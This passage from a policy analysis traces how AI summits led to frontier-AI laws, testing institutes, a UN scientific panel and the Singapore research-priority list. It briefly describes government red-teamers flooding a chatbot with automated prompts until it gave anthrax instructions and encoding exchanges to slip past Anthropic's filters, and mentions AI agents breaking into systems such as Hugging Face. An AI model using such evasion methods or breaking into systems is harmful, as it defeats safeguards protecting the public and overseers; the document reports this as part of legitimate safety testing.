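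The version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". This was close to the strictest Seoul promise, not to release a model whose risks a company can't keep below its threshold. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to make it more like California's. The changes removed the ban, which was the part of the bill that most resembled the Seoul commitments, but New York companies will still have to describe their safeguards.

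A South Korean parliamentary subcommittee approved an earlier version of the AI Basic Act in February 2023, before the Bletchley summit. The Act passed in December 2024, after South Korea hosted the Seoul summit that May, but this timing doesn't show that the summit led to it. The Act requires operators of very large systems to identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout a system's life, and companies at the Seoul summit promised to "identify, assess and manage" risks. The similar wording is only weak evidence of influence, because the words are standard in risk management and the Act is in Korean.

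Britain's record weakens the case that summits lead to laws. It hosted the Bletchley summit and co-hosted the one in Seoul, and in 2024 a new government promised to regulate the most advanced models. Ritchie and colleagues found in 2025 that it had yet to do so, and the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 still listed no bill on frontier AI. California and New York both have frontier AI laws, though neither signed anything at either summit.

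### China's versions

In December 2024 seventeen Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed AI Safety Commitments. In *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer (2025) compared these commitments with the Seoul text. He found similar promises and "sometimes identical language", and concluded that Seoul had directly inspired them. Seoul could have influenced them because the people behind its pledges had approached Chinese companies before the summit. One of those companies, Zhipu, signed both texts.

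But most of the overlap Singer describes predates the Seoul summit. Both texts include promises of adversarial testing, openness about what models can and can't do, more research on risks and the use of AI to solve global problems. In the Seoul text, most of these promises appear in an introductory paragraph that closely follows the White House commitments of July 2023, so the Chinese drafters could have taken them from either source. The Chinese promise to build organisational structures for safety is better evidence of Seoul's influence, because companies at the summit agreed to assign "roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources".

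Seoul may have inspired the Chinese companies' commitments, but they leave out its most important promise, the thresholds it added to the White House list. Singer suggests that the Chinese government wanted to encourage AI after an earlier crackdown on technology firms, and that red lines might have looked too restrictive. The Chinese text has more on protecting data and infrastructure, and a line on open-source models, which Chinese companies often release.

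The Chinese commitments may matter more than their voluntary status suggests. Singer points out that the industry alliance behind them takes guidance from the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Its working groups produced recommendations and a voluntary pledge in 2019 and 2020, and these became the basis for binding rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. The companies updated their commitments in July 2025. According to Zhang and colleagues, they promised to strengthen assessments of how people might abuse AI "in frontier fields", and five more companies signed.

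The official AI Safety Governance Framework is a separate document, issued by a national standards committee and China's cybersecurity emergency centre. Its second edition, published in September 2025, made preventing loss of control a principle of governance and called for more consensus on a joint response to the risk. The Bletchley summit, whose declaration China signed, may have prompted this, but the parallel doesn't show that it did. The phrase is common, and the concern is not new in China. The government's 2017 AI plan already called for the technology to be "safe, reliable and controllable", and the framework's first edition, in 2024, warned about AI seeking control.

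Zhang and colleagues write that other jurisdictions are "independently reaching similar conclusions" to China's about catastrophic risks. "Independently" is hard to defend for the EU, whose law copied Bletchley's words. It is also doubtful that China reached its conclusions independently, since Zhang and colleagues report that a Chinese state think tank referred to risk frameworks from the EU, Britain and leading AI developers in a 2025 study of AI security.

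Chinese technical standards have changed less than the framework. A national standard from April 2025 covers 31 kinds of risk in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. Zhang and colleagues find that China's rules still deal mainly with content and security, and they recommend requiring tests for catastrophic risks.

### The likely order of descent

The dates and the copied words suggest the following order. A parallel in the last column means that the link is only a guess.

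| Date | Text | Likely source | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | White House company commitments | Talks between companies and officials | – |
| September–December 2023 | Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks | Research on dangerous capabilities | Parallel; METR helped Anthropic |
| October 2023 | G7 Hiroshima code | White House commitments | Copying |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | No clear source for the phrase on control | – |
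| May 2024 | Seoul company pledges | White House commitments; company frameworks | Copying for the general promises; parallel for thresholds |
| 2024 | EU AI Act, recital 110 | Bletchley; Hiroshima code | Copying |
| December 2024 | Chinese companies' commitments | Seoul or the White House | Similar wording, in translation |
| July 2025 | EU code of practice | Recital 110; Seoul; company frameworks | Citation of the recital; copying from Seoul in a draft |
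| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Company frameworks; expert report | Citation |
| September 2025 | China's framework 2.0 | First edition; perhaps foreign work | Parallel |
| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act | California's law | Legislators agreed to align the two |

The rival explanation therefore holds for thresholds and the American state laws, but not for the EU's wording on control, which came from the Bletchley summit. But the summit did not produce the EU law itself, since the European Parliament had already voted for rules on large AI models in June 2023, almost five months earlier.

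The EU wording may also spread to technical standards. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the AI Act relies heavily on harmonised standards, which are detailed technical rules from European standards bodies. The code's drafters described it as a possible stopgap until those standards exist. If the standards repeat the code's definition of loss of control, they will add to a series of related texts that began at Bletchley.

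### What changes when a promise becomes law

| Rules | Who must comply | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul pledges | Companies that signed | Nobody officially | None |
| EU AI Act | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | State attorney general | $1 million per violation |
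| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers | State attorney general and a new oversight office | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of very large systems, for the safety duties | Science ministry | 30 million won, about $20,000 |
| Chinese companies' commitments | Companies that signed | The industry alliance, informally | None in the text |

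A company that never went to Seoul still has to obey these laws if it meets their conditions. Meta signed the Seoul pledges but refused in July 2025 to sign the EU code, which is voluntary. It still has to comply with the Act and show in some other way that it meets the requirements.

Regulators also learn more than the Seoul text promised them. The code (Samwald et al.) requires companies to give the AI Office their full framework within five business days of approving it, and normally a report on each model by the time they release it. If a model is involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must report it within five days of learning of the model's role, or within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The public may learn less than under the Seoul text, because the code requires companies to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary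 to deal with the risks.

A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could be fined up to $600 million under the EU Act, but only $1 million for one violation in California. Delaying a popular model for a month could easily cost more than $1 million, so the Californian fine alone would seldom make it cheaper to delay than to break the law. The EU fine might, if the company thought the AI Office was likely to impose it. The office could not enforce these rules until 2026 for new models, and cannot until 2027 for models already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*.

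None of these laws sets a common limit on acceptable risk. The EU code's drafters wanted companies to define their risk tiers on a comparable scale "where possible", but the final measure requires only that each company's own tiers be measurable. California also leaves the thresholds to the companies. A large developer there can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days, which is much like the Seoul rule on changing course. When Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, California's law had been in force for almost two months and did nothing to prevent it.

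## Which institutions came out of the summits, and what do they do?

Rules such as California's depend heavily on what companies report about their own models. To check those reports, a government needs staff who can test models, and hardly any government had such staff at the start of 2023. Five bodies that test AI models, or pool the evidence on them, have since been introduced at AI summits. The table compares them with a UN panel that began elsewhere.

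| Body | First announced | Money | People | Name in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | Bletchley, November 2023 | About £66 million a year | Over 100 technical staff | AI Security Institute |
| US institute | Bletchley, November 2023 | $10 million a year, plus a loan | Less than a third of the UK's staff | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence |
| Network of institutes | Seoul, May 2024 | Members pay for their own work | Members' staff | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science |
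| Survey of the science | Bletchley, November 2023 | The British government supports the secretariat | About 100 outside experts | International AI Safety Report |
| Chinese association | Paris, February 2025 | No published budget | Members' staff | China AI Safety and Development Association |
| UN panel | UN General Assembly, August 2025 | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund; amounts not published | 40 members | Independent International Scientific Panel on AI |

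### Britain had a taskforce first

In April 2023, seven months before the Bletchley summit, the British government announced a £100 million taskforce on the most capable AI models, so the summit can't have given ministers the idea of hiring their own experts. At a Downing Street meeting that May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, how fast AI was advancing. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story carried by The Star, traces the institute to that meeting, but the government had already announced the taskforce. The meeting may explain the summit, which Sunak announced two weeks later, better than it explains the institute.

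The summit gave the taskforce a deadline and a lot of publicity, and Sunak used the occasion to turn it into a permanent institute. The summit deserves less credit for the institute's access to models, because Sunak had already said in June 2023 that the same three companies would give his government early or priority access. At Bletchley, developers agreed more specifically to tests before release, but most were slow to allow them.

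The institute tells governments what risks advanced AI poses, concentrating on cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, and the manipulation of people. It can't order a company to do anything, and companies don't tell it how they train their best models. Its staff can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many of them turned down much higher pay from AI companies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, sold his stake in Anthropic after he joined, when investors valued the company at a small fraction of what it is worth now.

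Much of the work is attacking models to find their weaknesses. When a New York Times reporter visited in May 2026, four testers were trying to get a chatbot to give instructions for making anthrax. It refused, so they sent it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. The team had recently broken through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Xander Davies, who leads the team, said companies try to fix the weaknesses the team finds and report back.

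Anthropic described a more specific case in September 2025. British and American government testers had examined prototypes of the filters that keep its Claude models from helping with dangerous weapons. They found a way to encode harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic said it restructured its safeguards instead of only fixing that one flaw. The account is credible because a company has little motive to invent a flaw in its own product, though it does have a motive to advertise its cooperation with governments. Someone else might have found the flaw later, since Anthropic also pays outsiders to look for such weaknesses. Even so, the government testers' findings led Anthropic to change its safeguards voluntarily.

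### The American institute

On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST new duties on AI testing. On 1 November his vice-president, Kamala Harris, who was in London for the summit, announced an AI safety institute within NIST. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* attributes the institute to the order, while CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* describes it as launched at the summit. The institute's work came from the order, but the summit probably influenced the date of the announcement and perhaps the name, because Sunak had announced Britain's "AI Safety Institute" six days before Harris spoke.

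Biden's government had presented the institute at an international summit. The institute's troubles began when Trump returned to office. By February, Fortune (2025) was quoting policy groups alarmed by reports of coming staff cuts. In June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* found that its main job had hardly changed. The center would still test models and deal with companies on the government's behalf. But the U.S. Department of Commerce also told it to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

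The testing agreements nevertheless multiplied. The institute had signed up OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, and in May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened or missing safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do, not only what it refuses to do. The agreements also allow tests in classified settings. NIST had renegotiated the older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and Trump's AI plan, so by 2026 little in them came from the Bletchley summit.

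These agreements don't require anyone to act on the results, and the centre lost influence through the rest of the year. In April the White House had removed its new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that in June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The centre seems to have tested Anthropic's Mythos model only days before the administration restricted exports of Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Its findings apparently had little influence compared with the views of the president's advisers.

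Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In September Trump told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*, 2026), and the centre soon had its third name in three years. By November officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press (published in Broadband Breakfast as *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026). Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry. Others think the centre might gain influence and money by being closer to the president.

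An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency in charge, and only requires that NIST be consulted. Tanner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this access would feed into the centre's tests or run alongside them.

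### Do the institutes outlast the politicians who made them?

Britain's institute has done much better, although Britain also changed government. Labour replaced Sunak's Conservatives in July 2024 and kept the institute. In February 2025, days after Britain had refused to sign the Paris statement, ministers replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and told it to leave aside bias and freedom of speech. The UK AI Security Institute calls this a "more focused remit". The change was a loss for people who worry mainly about discrimination, but work continued on the catastrophic risks that the Bletchley declaration stressed.

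The British institute has far more money than the American centre. Mint's *AI oversight* puts the British institute's budget at about £66 million a year, or roughly $88 million, which is almost nine times the American centre's regular $10 million. Transformer puts the ratio at about six because it also counts half of a $10 million loan that the centre is spending over two years. In October 2026 the British government promised another £120 million, nearly two years' worth of the institute's current budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* (2026) reports the same sum from the government's budget.

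Events probably explain that increase better than any summit does. The break-ins by AI agents over the summer could have caused it. Governments and companies also took websites offline because AI models had found serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, but that happened too late to be the cause. Ministers announced the increase two days afterwards, and a budget takes longer than that to prepare.

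According to Transformer, the safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute but none found by the American centre. The centre may also have found weaknesses and reported them privately.

The British institute's allies inside its government explain the difference better than legal status does. The institute's technology chief, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, according to the UK AI Security Institute. The American centre lost its director partly because the White House disliked his former employer. Neither body has a law of its own. Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress in October 2024 to give the American institute a legal basis, according to CSIS. Almost two years later, a bill to do so had got as far as a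 House committee, which had also raised the centre's funding in the text to $20 million. British ministers promised in 2024 to give their institute a legal basis but haven't done so.

So far both institutes have kept testing models through a change of government. The American one lost the power to publish its findings, and Congress never voted on the change. A law could protect publication, but a president could still ignore the findings.

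### The network begun at Seoul

The summits deserve the most credit for the international network. In Seoul in May 2024, ten countries and the European Union signed a statement of intent on AI safety science, and Gina Raimondo, then the US commerce secretary, launched the network. The institutes had already begun to work in pairs. Britain had signed an agreement with the United States that April and had partnerships with Canada and France. Without the Seoul summit, the institutes would probably have formed more pairs but no shared network, at least for a while.

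The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, made up of nine countries and the EU, first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement but were not members, while Kenya was a member but had not signed. The network's founding statement covered coordinating research and sharing tests but set no targets, so CSIS urged the members to agree on goals, deadlines and a way to divide the work.

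For the San Francisco meeting, the American, British and Singaporean institutes jointly tested Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model that anyone could download. They measured its general knowledge, its ability to work in several languages, and how often it invented facts that were missing from a text it had been given. The main lesson was that small differences in how each team set up the exercise could change the scores. A reassuring result from one country is of little use to another if the two would have got different scores from the same model. The exercise needed no special access and didn't lead Meta to change anything.

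Belonging to the network doesn't give members access to unreleased models either. When Anthropic withheld Mythos from the public in April 2026, Britain's institute was the only government body outside the United States that the company allowed to test it, according to The Star. The other eight members had to rely on what the British institute published six days later, which may have been quite useful to them but was available without the network.

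The members have since dropped "safety" from the network's name too. By February 2026, when the UK AI Security Institute published a post on what the members agreed about testing, it was called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name may make it easier for the American centre to stay. Much of the newer cooperation is again between pairs of countries. The UK AI Security Institute announced a closer partnership with its Australian counterpart in May 2026 and a joint statement with Germany in June. Australia had opened its institute that year, after Leung visited the country's government leaders in 2025.

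### The Report and its readers

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned what became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Bengio. About 30 countries, the EU and the UN nominated advisers, who could comment on drafts, but the writers decided the content. An interim version came out just before the Seoul summit, the first full report just before Paris and the second just before New Delhi. The Report makes no policy recommendations. The Bletchley summit clearly created it, though somebody would probably have assembled a similar survey before long.

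The June 2025 expert report that California's Governor Newsom requested, and that SB 53 cites, adopted the international Report's division of risks into malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. This connects the Bletchley summit to an American state law, but only weakly. The law would have looked much the same without the three categories, and Rishi Bommasani, one of the Californian report's lead writers, had also helped to write the interim version of the international Report. The EU's draft code cited the interim Report too, but that is weak evidence of the Report's influence because Bengio helped to write both.

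The change of mood in Washington has affected the Report. The United States declined to back the 2026 edition, as Bengio confirmed to Time magazine, but the edition still came out on schedule.

### China's association

Chinese institutions presented the China AI Safety and Development Association at the Paris summit in February 2025. The association is a coalition of existing universities, laboratories and state think tanks, including Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, although The Star counts China among the countries with an institute like Britain's. Its members are mostly responsible for any testing. Singer, who compared the Chinese and Seoul company pledges, and two co-authors wrote in 2025 that the association's main role was to represent China in discussions abroad.

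This makes the summits a likely cause of the association's form, though not of the research. Chinese scientists were studying AI safety long before the Paris summit, but other countries had created institutes that wanted a Chinese counterpart, and there was none. The summit then gave the association an occasion to launch. The association is still outside the network, so it attends conferences but takes no part in the joint tests. It would be stronger evidence of an effect if a Chinese company changed a model because of something the association found.

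### A panel from the General Assembly

The UN pursued a similar idea separately. Secretary-General António Guterres set up an advisory body on AI in October 2023, about a week before Bletchley, which recommended a scientific panel, as he recalled in the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. Member states promised one in 2024, created it by resolution in August 2025, and appointed its members in February 2026 over American objections. This suggests that governments would have commissioned a survey of the science even without the AI summits. But the panel's first report came out in July 2026, more than two years after the interim version of the Bletchley report.

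Forty experts from every region serve on the panel for three years, with Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. The panel covers jobs, human rights and the environment as well as safety. Its first report found few methods for controlling highly autonomous systems, and concluded that most countries, even rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models (summarised in The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*). This lack of expertise supports the case for national institutes. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

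Critics doubt the panel's independence. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, point out that governments appointed the members and that the UN's political calendar sets the deadlines. They compare the panel with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose summaries governments approve line by line, and say it is unclear whether states can filter this panel's work in the same way. The panel's report names its donors but not how much each gave or on what conditions, and it contains no declarations of the members' interests. It also warns against relying on developers' tests of their own models, but relies on them for many of its claims about what AI can do. Tucker and colleagues say that none of this is evidence of capture.

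In September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. The UN acknowledged conflicts of interest. These ties don't show that a donor influenced a finding, but the panel's only power is its credibility, so even suspicion can damage it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* warns that such bodies lose authority when they fail to balance scientific freedom against what governments will accept. Publishing every member's interests and every donation would be an easy first step.

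The report's first audience was the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. More than 1,500 written submissions had arrived beforehand. Governments ranked help with building their own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about adoption and growth. Tanner and colleagues report that some participants in a later discussion valued the meeting as the first real chance for poorer countries to shape global AI governance, while others found it abstract. The General Assembly has authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027. The panel's term runs well beyond that, so unless governments renew the dialogue, it will end while the panel is still writing reports for it.

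## Do agreed lists of research priorities change what is researched?

The UN panel found few methods for controlling highly autonomous AI systems, so researchers still have to develop more. Singapore's government has twice brought researchers together to agree on which problems to work on first. The resulting list, the Singapore Consensus, has no dedicated funding.

### How the Singapore Consensus is made

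Eight academics, including Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, prepared a draft of *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* for the first meeting on 26 April 2025. The draft drew on the International AI Safety Report and at least thirteen other sources, many of them existing lists of priorities (Bengio, Maharaj and colleagues, 2025). More than 100 people from 11 countries attended the meeting and commented on the draft. The final text came out twelve days later, so the drafters had probably settled most of it before the meeting.

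The second meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the new edition followed in July. According to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a steering committee of fourteen oversaw the new edition. All eight members of the earlier committee returned, and Andrew Yao joined them, so the committee now includes all four founders of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. The three lead writers came from Harvard, Cambridge and Concordia AI. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Huawei and staff of the British, Japanese and South Korean institutes.

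All the contributors took part as individuals, so a Huawei researcher's name on the list does not commit Huawei to anything. The writers revised the text through several rounds of comments and aimed to record "points of broad consensus", which need not be unanimous. A contributor who knows one chapter well may have no firm opinion on the others.

The 2025 edition had three areas: assessing the risks of AI systems, building trustworthy systems, and controlling them once they are in use. Societal resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from AI failures and misuse, was a subsection of the third. The 2026 edition made it a fourth area, because a growing number of incidents had convinced the authors that prevention alone would not be enough.

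A companion report added ten principles for managing AI agents:

- **Design:** give an agent only the access its task requires, make its identity traceable, and keep records that others can audit.
- **Testing:** validate it before release, prepare it for attacks, and check that it stays stable when it works with other agents.
- **Operation:** keep checking its safety while it runs, make it possible to interrupt, make its behaviour understandable, and have humans oversee it.

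These are closer to rules for companies than to research topics. A company that adopted one would reach step 2 on the four-step scale, but many of the practices came from developers who already used them.

### Why a list might work, and why it might not

A list that many respected researchers support can help funders who aren't AI experts tell which proposals matter. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, the Singaporean agency that helps run the meetings, wants to speed up investment in safety research and make the most of limited resources, according to its *International Scientific Exchange 2026*. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the agency's officials describe the Consensus as a shared roadmap and common language for countries that want to work together.

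The list could also make a subject respectable. A doctoral student who wants to study how an AI system might escape human control could show a sceptical supervisor that researchers from Google DeepMind, Alibaba and Tsinghua contributed to a text that lists the topic as a priority.

But a list can guide funding only if it leaves things out. The 2026 edition's note for policymakers has about 35 research directions under seven headings, from cyberattacks to mental health, and five more that apply to all seven. The executive summary calls three groups of problems critical: misuse, models that anyone can download, and AI systems that resist oversight. These are so broad that most safety researchers could probably fit their work into one. Game theory suggests that people may believe experts' rankings even when they distrust the experts' warnings, but the 2026 edition ranks almost nothing, so a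 funder who could afford only two projects would learn little about which to choose.

Contributors also have a reason to endorse their own work. One of the 2026 priorities is to use AI systems that don't act on their own as safer guardrails for those that do. LawZero, a non-profit that Bengio founded, is developing such a system, and one of its staff contributed to the Consensus. The idea may well be good, since experts tend to work on what they think is important, but Bengio would surely be pursuing it even if the Consensus hadn't listed it.

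Some of the influence ran from funders to the Consensus. The sources for the 2025 draft included a list of priorities that Britain's institute had written for its own grant fund. If the fund's grants now match the Consensus, that may be because the committee used the fund's list.

### The meeting that did bring money

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a meeting in Puerto Rico for AI researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics. Russell and Max Tegmark, who both later joined the Singapore committees, helped organise it. The meeting was meant to identify promising research directions, according to the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), which links to an open letter and a list of research priorities.

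Elon Musk, one of the speakers, gave $10 million for research grants ten days after the meeting ended, according to CSER (2015), a Cambridge research centre that had supported the meeting. The institute then published a call for proposals with an expanded list of priorities. Nearly 300 applicants responded, and in July the institute chose 37 projects to share about $7 million, according to Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*. That is an average of about $190,000 each. Most of the money was Musk's, but Open Philanthropy, an American funder, added $1,186,000 because it thought there were more good proposals than Musk's money could cover.

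Musk explained that leading AI researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed with them. This is strong evidence that the researchers' public agreement influenced him, although the quotation comes from the organisation that received his money. He was already an adviser to CSER, so he may have been worried about AI before the meeting. Without the meeting, he might still have funded such research eventually, but probably not within ten days or through this programme. There is therefore a good case that the meeting led to step 3, where an actor commits money.

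It is less clear how much the money changed the research. Open Philanthropy thought some of the projects would probably have found funding elsewhere, though it doubted that most would. The small budgets may have put off some strong applicants. Open Philanthropy also noticed that the winning projects included rather little work on deep learning, the method behind today's leading models, so even a funded agenda can miss the subjects that later matter most.

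The Puerto Rico conference had a donor ready to pay and an organiser able to distribute the money. It also took place when AI safety was barely a field, and Open Philanthropy called the grant competition the field's first formal call for proposals. By 2025 several funders already had their own priorities, so a new list could make less difference.

### Did Singapore change anyone's plans?

The participants in Singapore in 2025 also included staff of funders such as Schmidt Sciences, an American philanthropy, and ARIA, a British government agency for ambitious research. Both sponsor *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, the Cooperative AI Foundation's joint call with Google DeepMind and others for research on how AI agents interact. The 2026 Consensus covers the same subject. But the call first cites other research, from 2021 and 2025, to make its case, so its sponsors had reasons that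 did not come from the Consensus.

Plans for work on societal resilience also existed in 2024, two years before the Consensus gave resilience its own chapter. UK AISI's *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* describes the institute's planned programme on the safety of the systems and infrastructure around AI models.

Singapore will spend more than US$779 million on public AI research by 2030, with "responsible AI" among the priorities, according to The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research*. That priority is too broad to attribute to the Consensus, and the government was already funding AI research through a national programme, AI Singapore. AI Singapore's *AI RESEARCH-GOVERNANCE* announced a 2025 grant call for teams that combine technical experts with scholars from the social sciences and humanities, whereas the Consensus covers only the technical part of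 such work.

In at least one joint project on a subject in the Consensus, Singapore AISI and its South Korean counterpart tested whether AI agents could complete routine tasks without leaking data. Staff from the South Korean institute contributed to the 2026 edition of the Consensus. But members of the international network had been running joint tests since 2024, so the two institutes may not have needed the Consensus to suggest a joint test.

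A better candidate is a small pilot scheme that Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed to other leaders on 28 October 2026. Countries would agree on common categories of AI incidents and share information about them. The Consensus had made shared incident reporting a priority three months earlier, and officials from Wong's government had helped write it. Both Wong and the Consensus pointed to how the aviation industry shares safety information. But aviation is an obvious comparison, and The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety* links the proposal to the recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google.

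No known funding call cites the Consensus as its reason. This is only weak evidence that the Consensus had no effect, because grant calls are scattered across many websites and funders rarely explain where they got an idea. For now, the public evidence supports placing the Consensus no higher than step 1.

### What can rivals safely study together?

The Consensus could also help by showing competing countries where they can cooperate at little risk. For this it relies partly on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), which judges four areas of research by four risks of working together. Joint safety research might make AI more capable everywhere, help a rival to catch up, reveal secrets, or give someone the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software.

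| Area | Example | A main worry | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Checking how much computing power a country used to train a model | Inspectors may learn how a data centre protects itself | Less challenging |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | A country may shape the standard to suit its own companies | Less challenging |
| Infrastructure | Shared computing power or software | A rival may use it to build dangerous systems | More challenging |
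| Evaluations | Testing what a model knows about chemical weapons | The tests may contain national secrets | More challenging |

Verification looks safer because it only confirms a claim that someone has already made. Bucknall and colleagues compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, whose members could fly over each other's territory but only with sensors of an agreed resolution. They also give an example of sharing safety technology with a rival: in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent anyone from detonating a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

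These judgements are reasoned opinions about risk, and the paper doesn't compare the benefits of the four areas. A subject could be safe to share and still not be worth much effort. The Consensus presents cooperation on evaluations more optimistically than the paper does. Both editions of the Consensus cite the paper when they list "risk evaluations" among the subjects on which rivals could cooperate, but Bucknall and colleagues rated evaluations as one of the two harder areas. The paper also isn't independent support for the Consensus, because Bengio and several others worked on both.

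Research cooperation between the United States and China is much older than the Consensus. In 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common source of foreign co-authors for American AI safety researchers, and it still held that position in 2022, the last year for which Bucknall and colleagues have complete figures. Most American AI safety papers had no foreign co-author. China Focus argues that research cooperation on AI governance grew even as official cooperation broke down, and cites the Consensus as an example. But most of its evidence is meetings and joint texts, which can increase without any increase in joint research.

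### What a before-and-after comparison would need

Nobody seems to have compared grants or papers from before and after the Consensus. A comparison would need several years of records from before May 2025, because a subject that was already growing would probably have kept growing without it. People sorting the grants by subject shouldn't know when each was awarded, or they might find the pattern they expect.

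They would also need subjects that the Consensus does not promote, but it promotes so many that few remain. They could instead compare the two editions, because societal resilience became more prominent in 2026 while the prominence of other subjects did not change.

Suppose grants for resilience rise from $10 million to $18 million in the year after the second edition, while grants for the other subjects rise by 50%. At that rate, resilience grants would have reached $15 million, leaving $3 million unexplained. If they had already been growing 20 percentage points faster than the rest, they would have reached $17 million, leaving $1 million unexplained.

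Even that might have nothing to do with the Consensus. The second edition came out in July 2026, the same month that OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in gave funders a new reason to pay for resilience. Papers would be even harder to interpret, because someone who began a project after reading the new edition may not publish a paper until 2027 or later.

Funders' own documents would therefore be more useful than totals. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, a call for technical safety research, records what one large funder wanted in 2025. If Open Philanthropy's next call adds a subject from the Consensus, its staff could say where the idea came from. The Singapore organisers could also ask contributors at the next meeting which projects they had started or dropped because of the list.

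## What has China's World AI Conference produced?

The World AI Conference, China's main AI gathering, is far larger than the small Singapore meetings, which deal only with safety research. It has taken place in Shanghai every year since 2018 and is mainly a trade fair, where most people's main interest is not safety. In July 2026 it drew more than 400,000 visitors in four days, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC ends in Shanghai on a high note* (2026). Officials had expected companies to launch more than 300 products there.

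The conference has also become a diplomatic event. China's foreign ministry and four other national bodies organise it with the city of Shanghai. The premier, Li Qiang, spoke there in 2025, and Xi Jinping opened it in 2026. Representatives of more than 40 countries and international organisations attended in 2025, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025). In 2026 the number was 102, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026).

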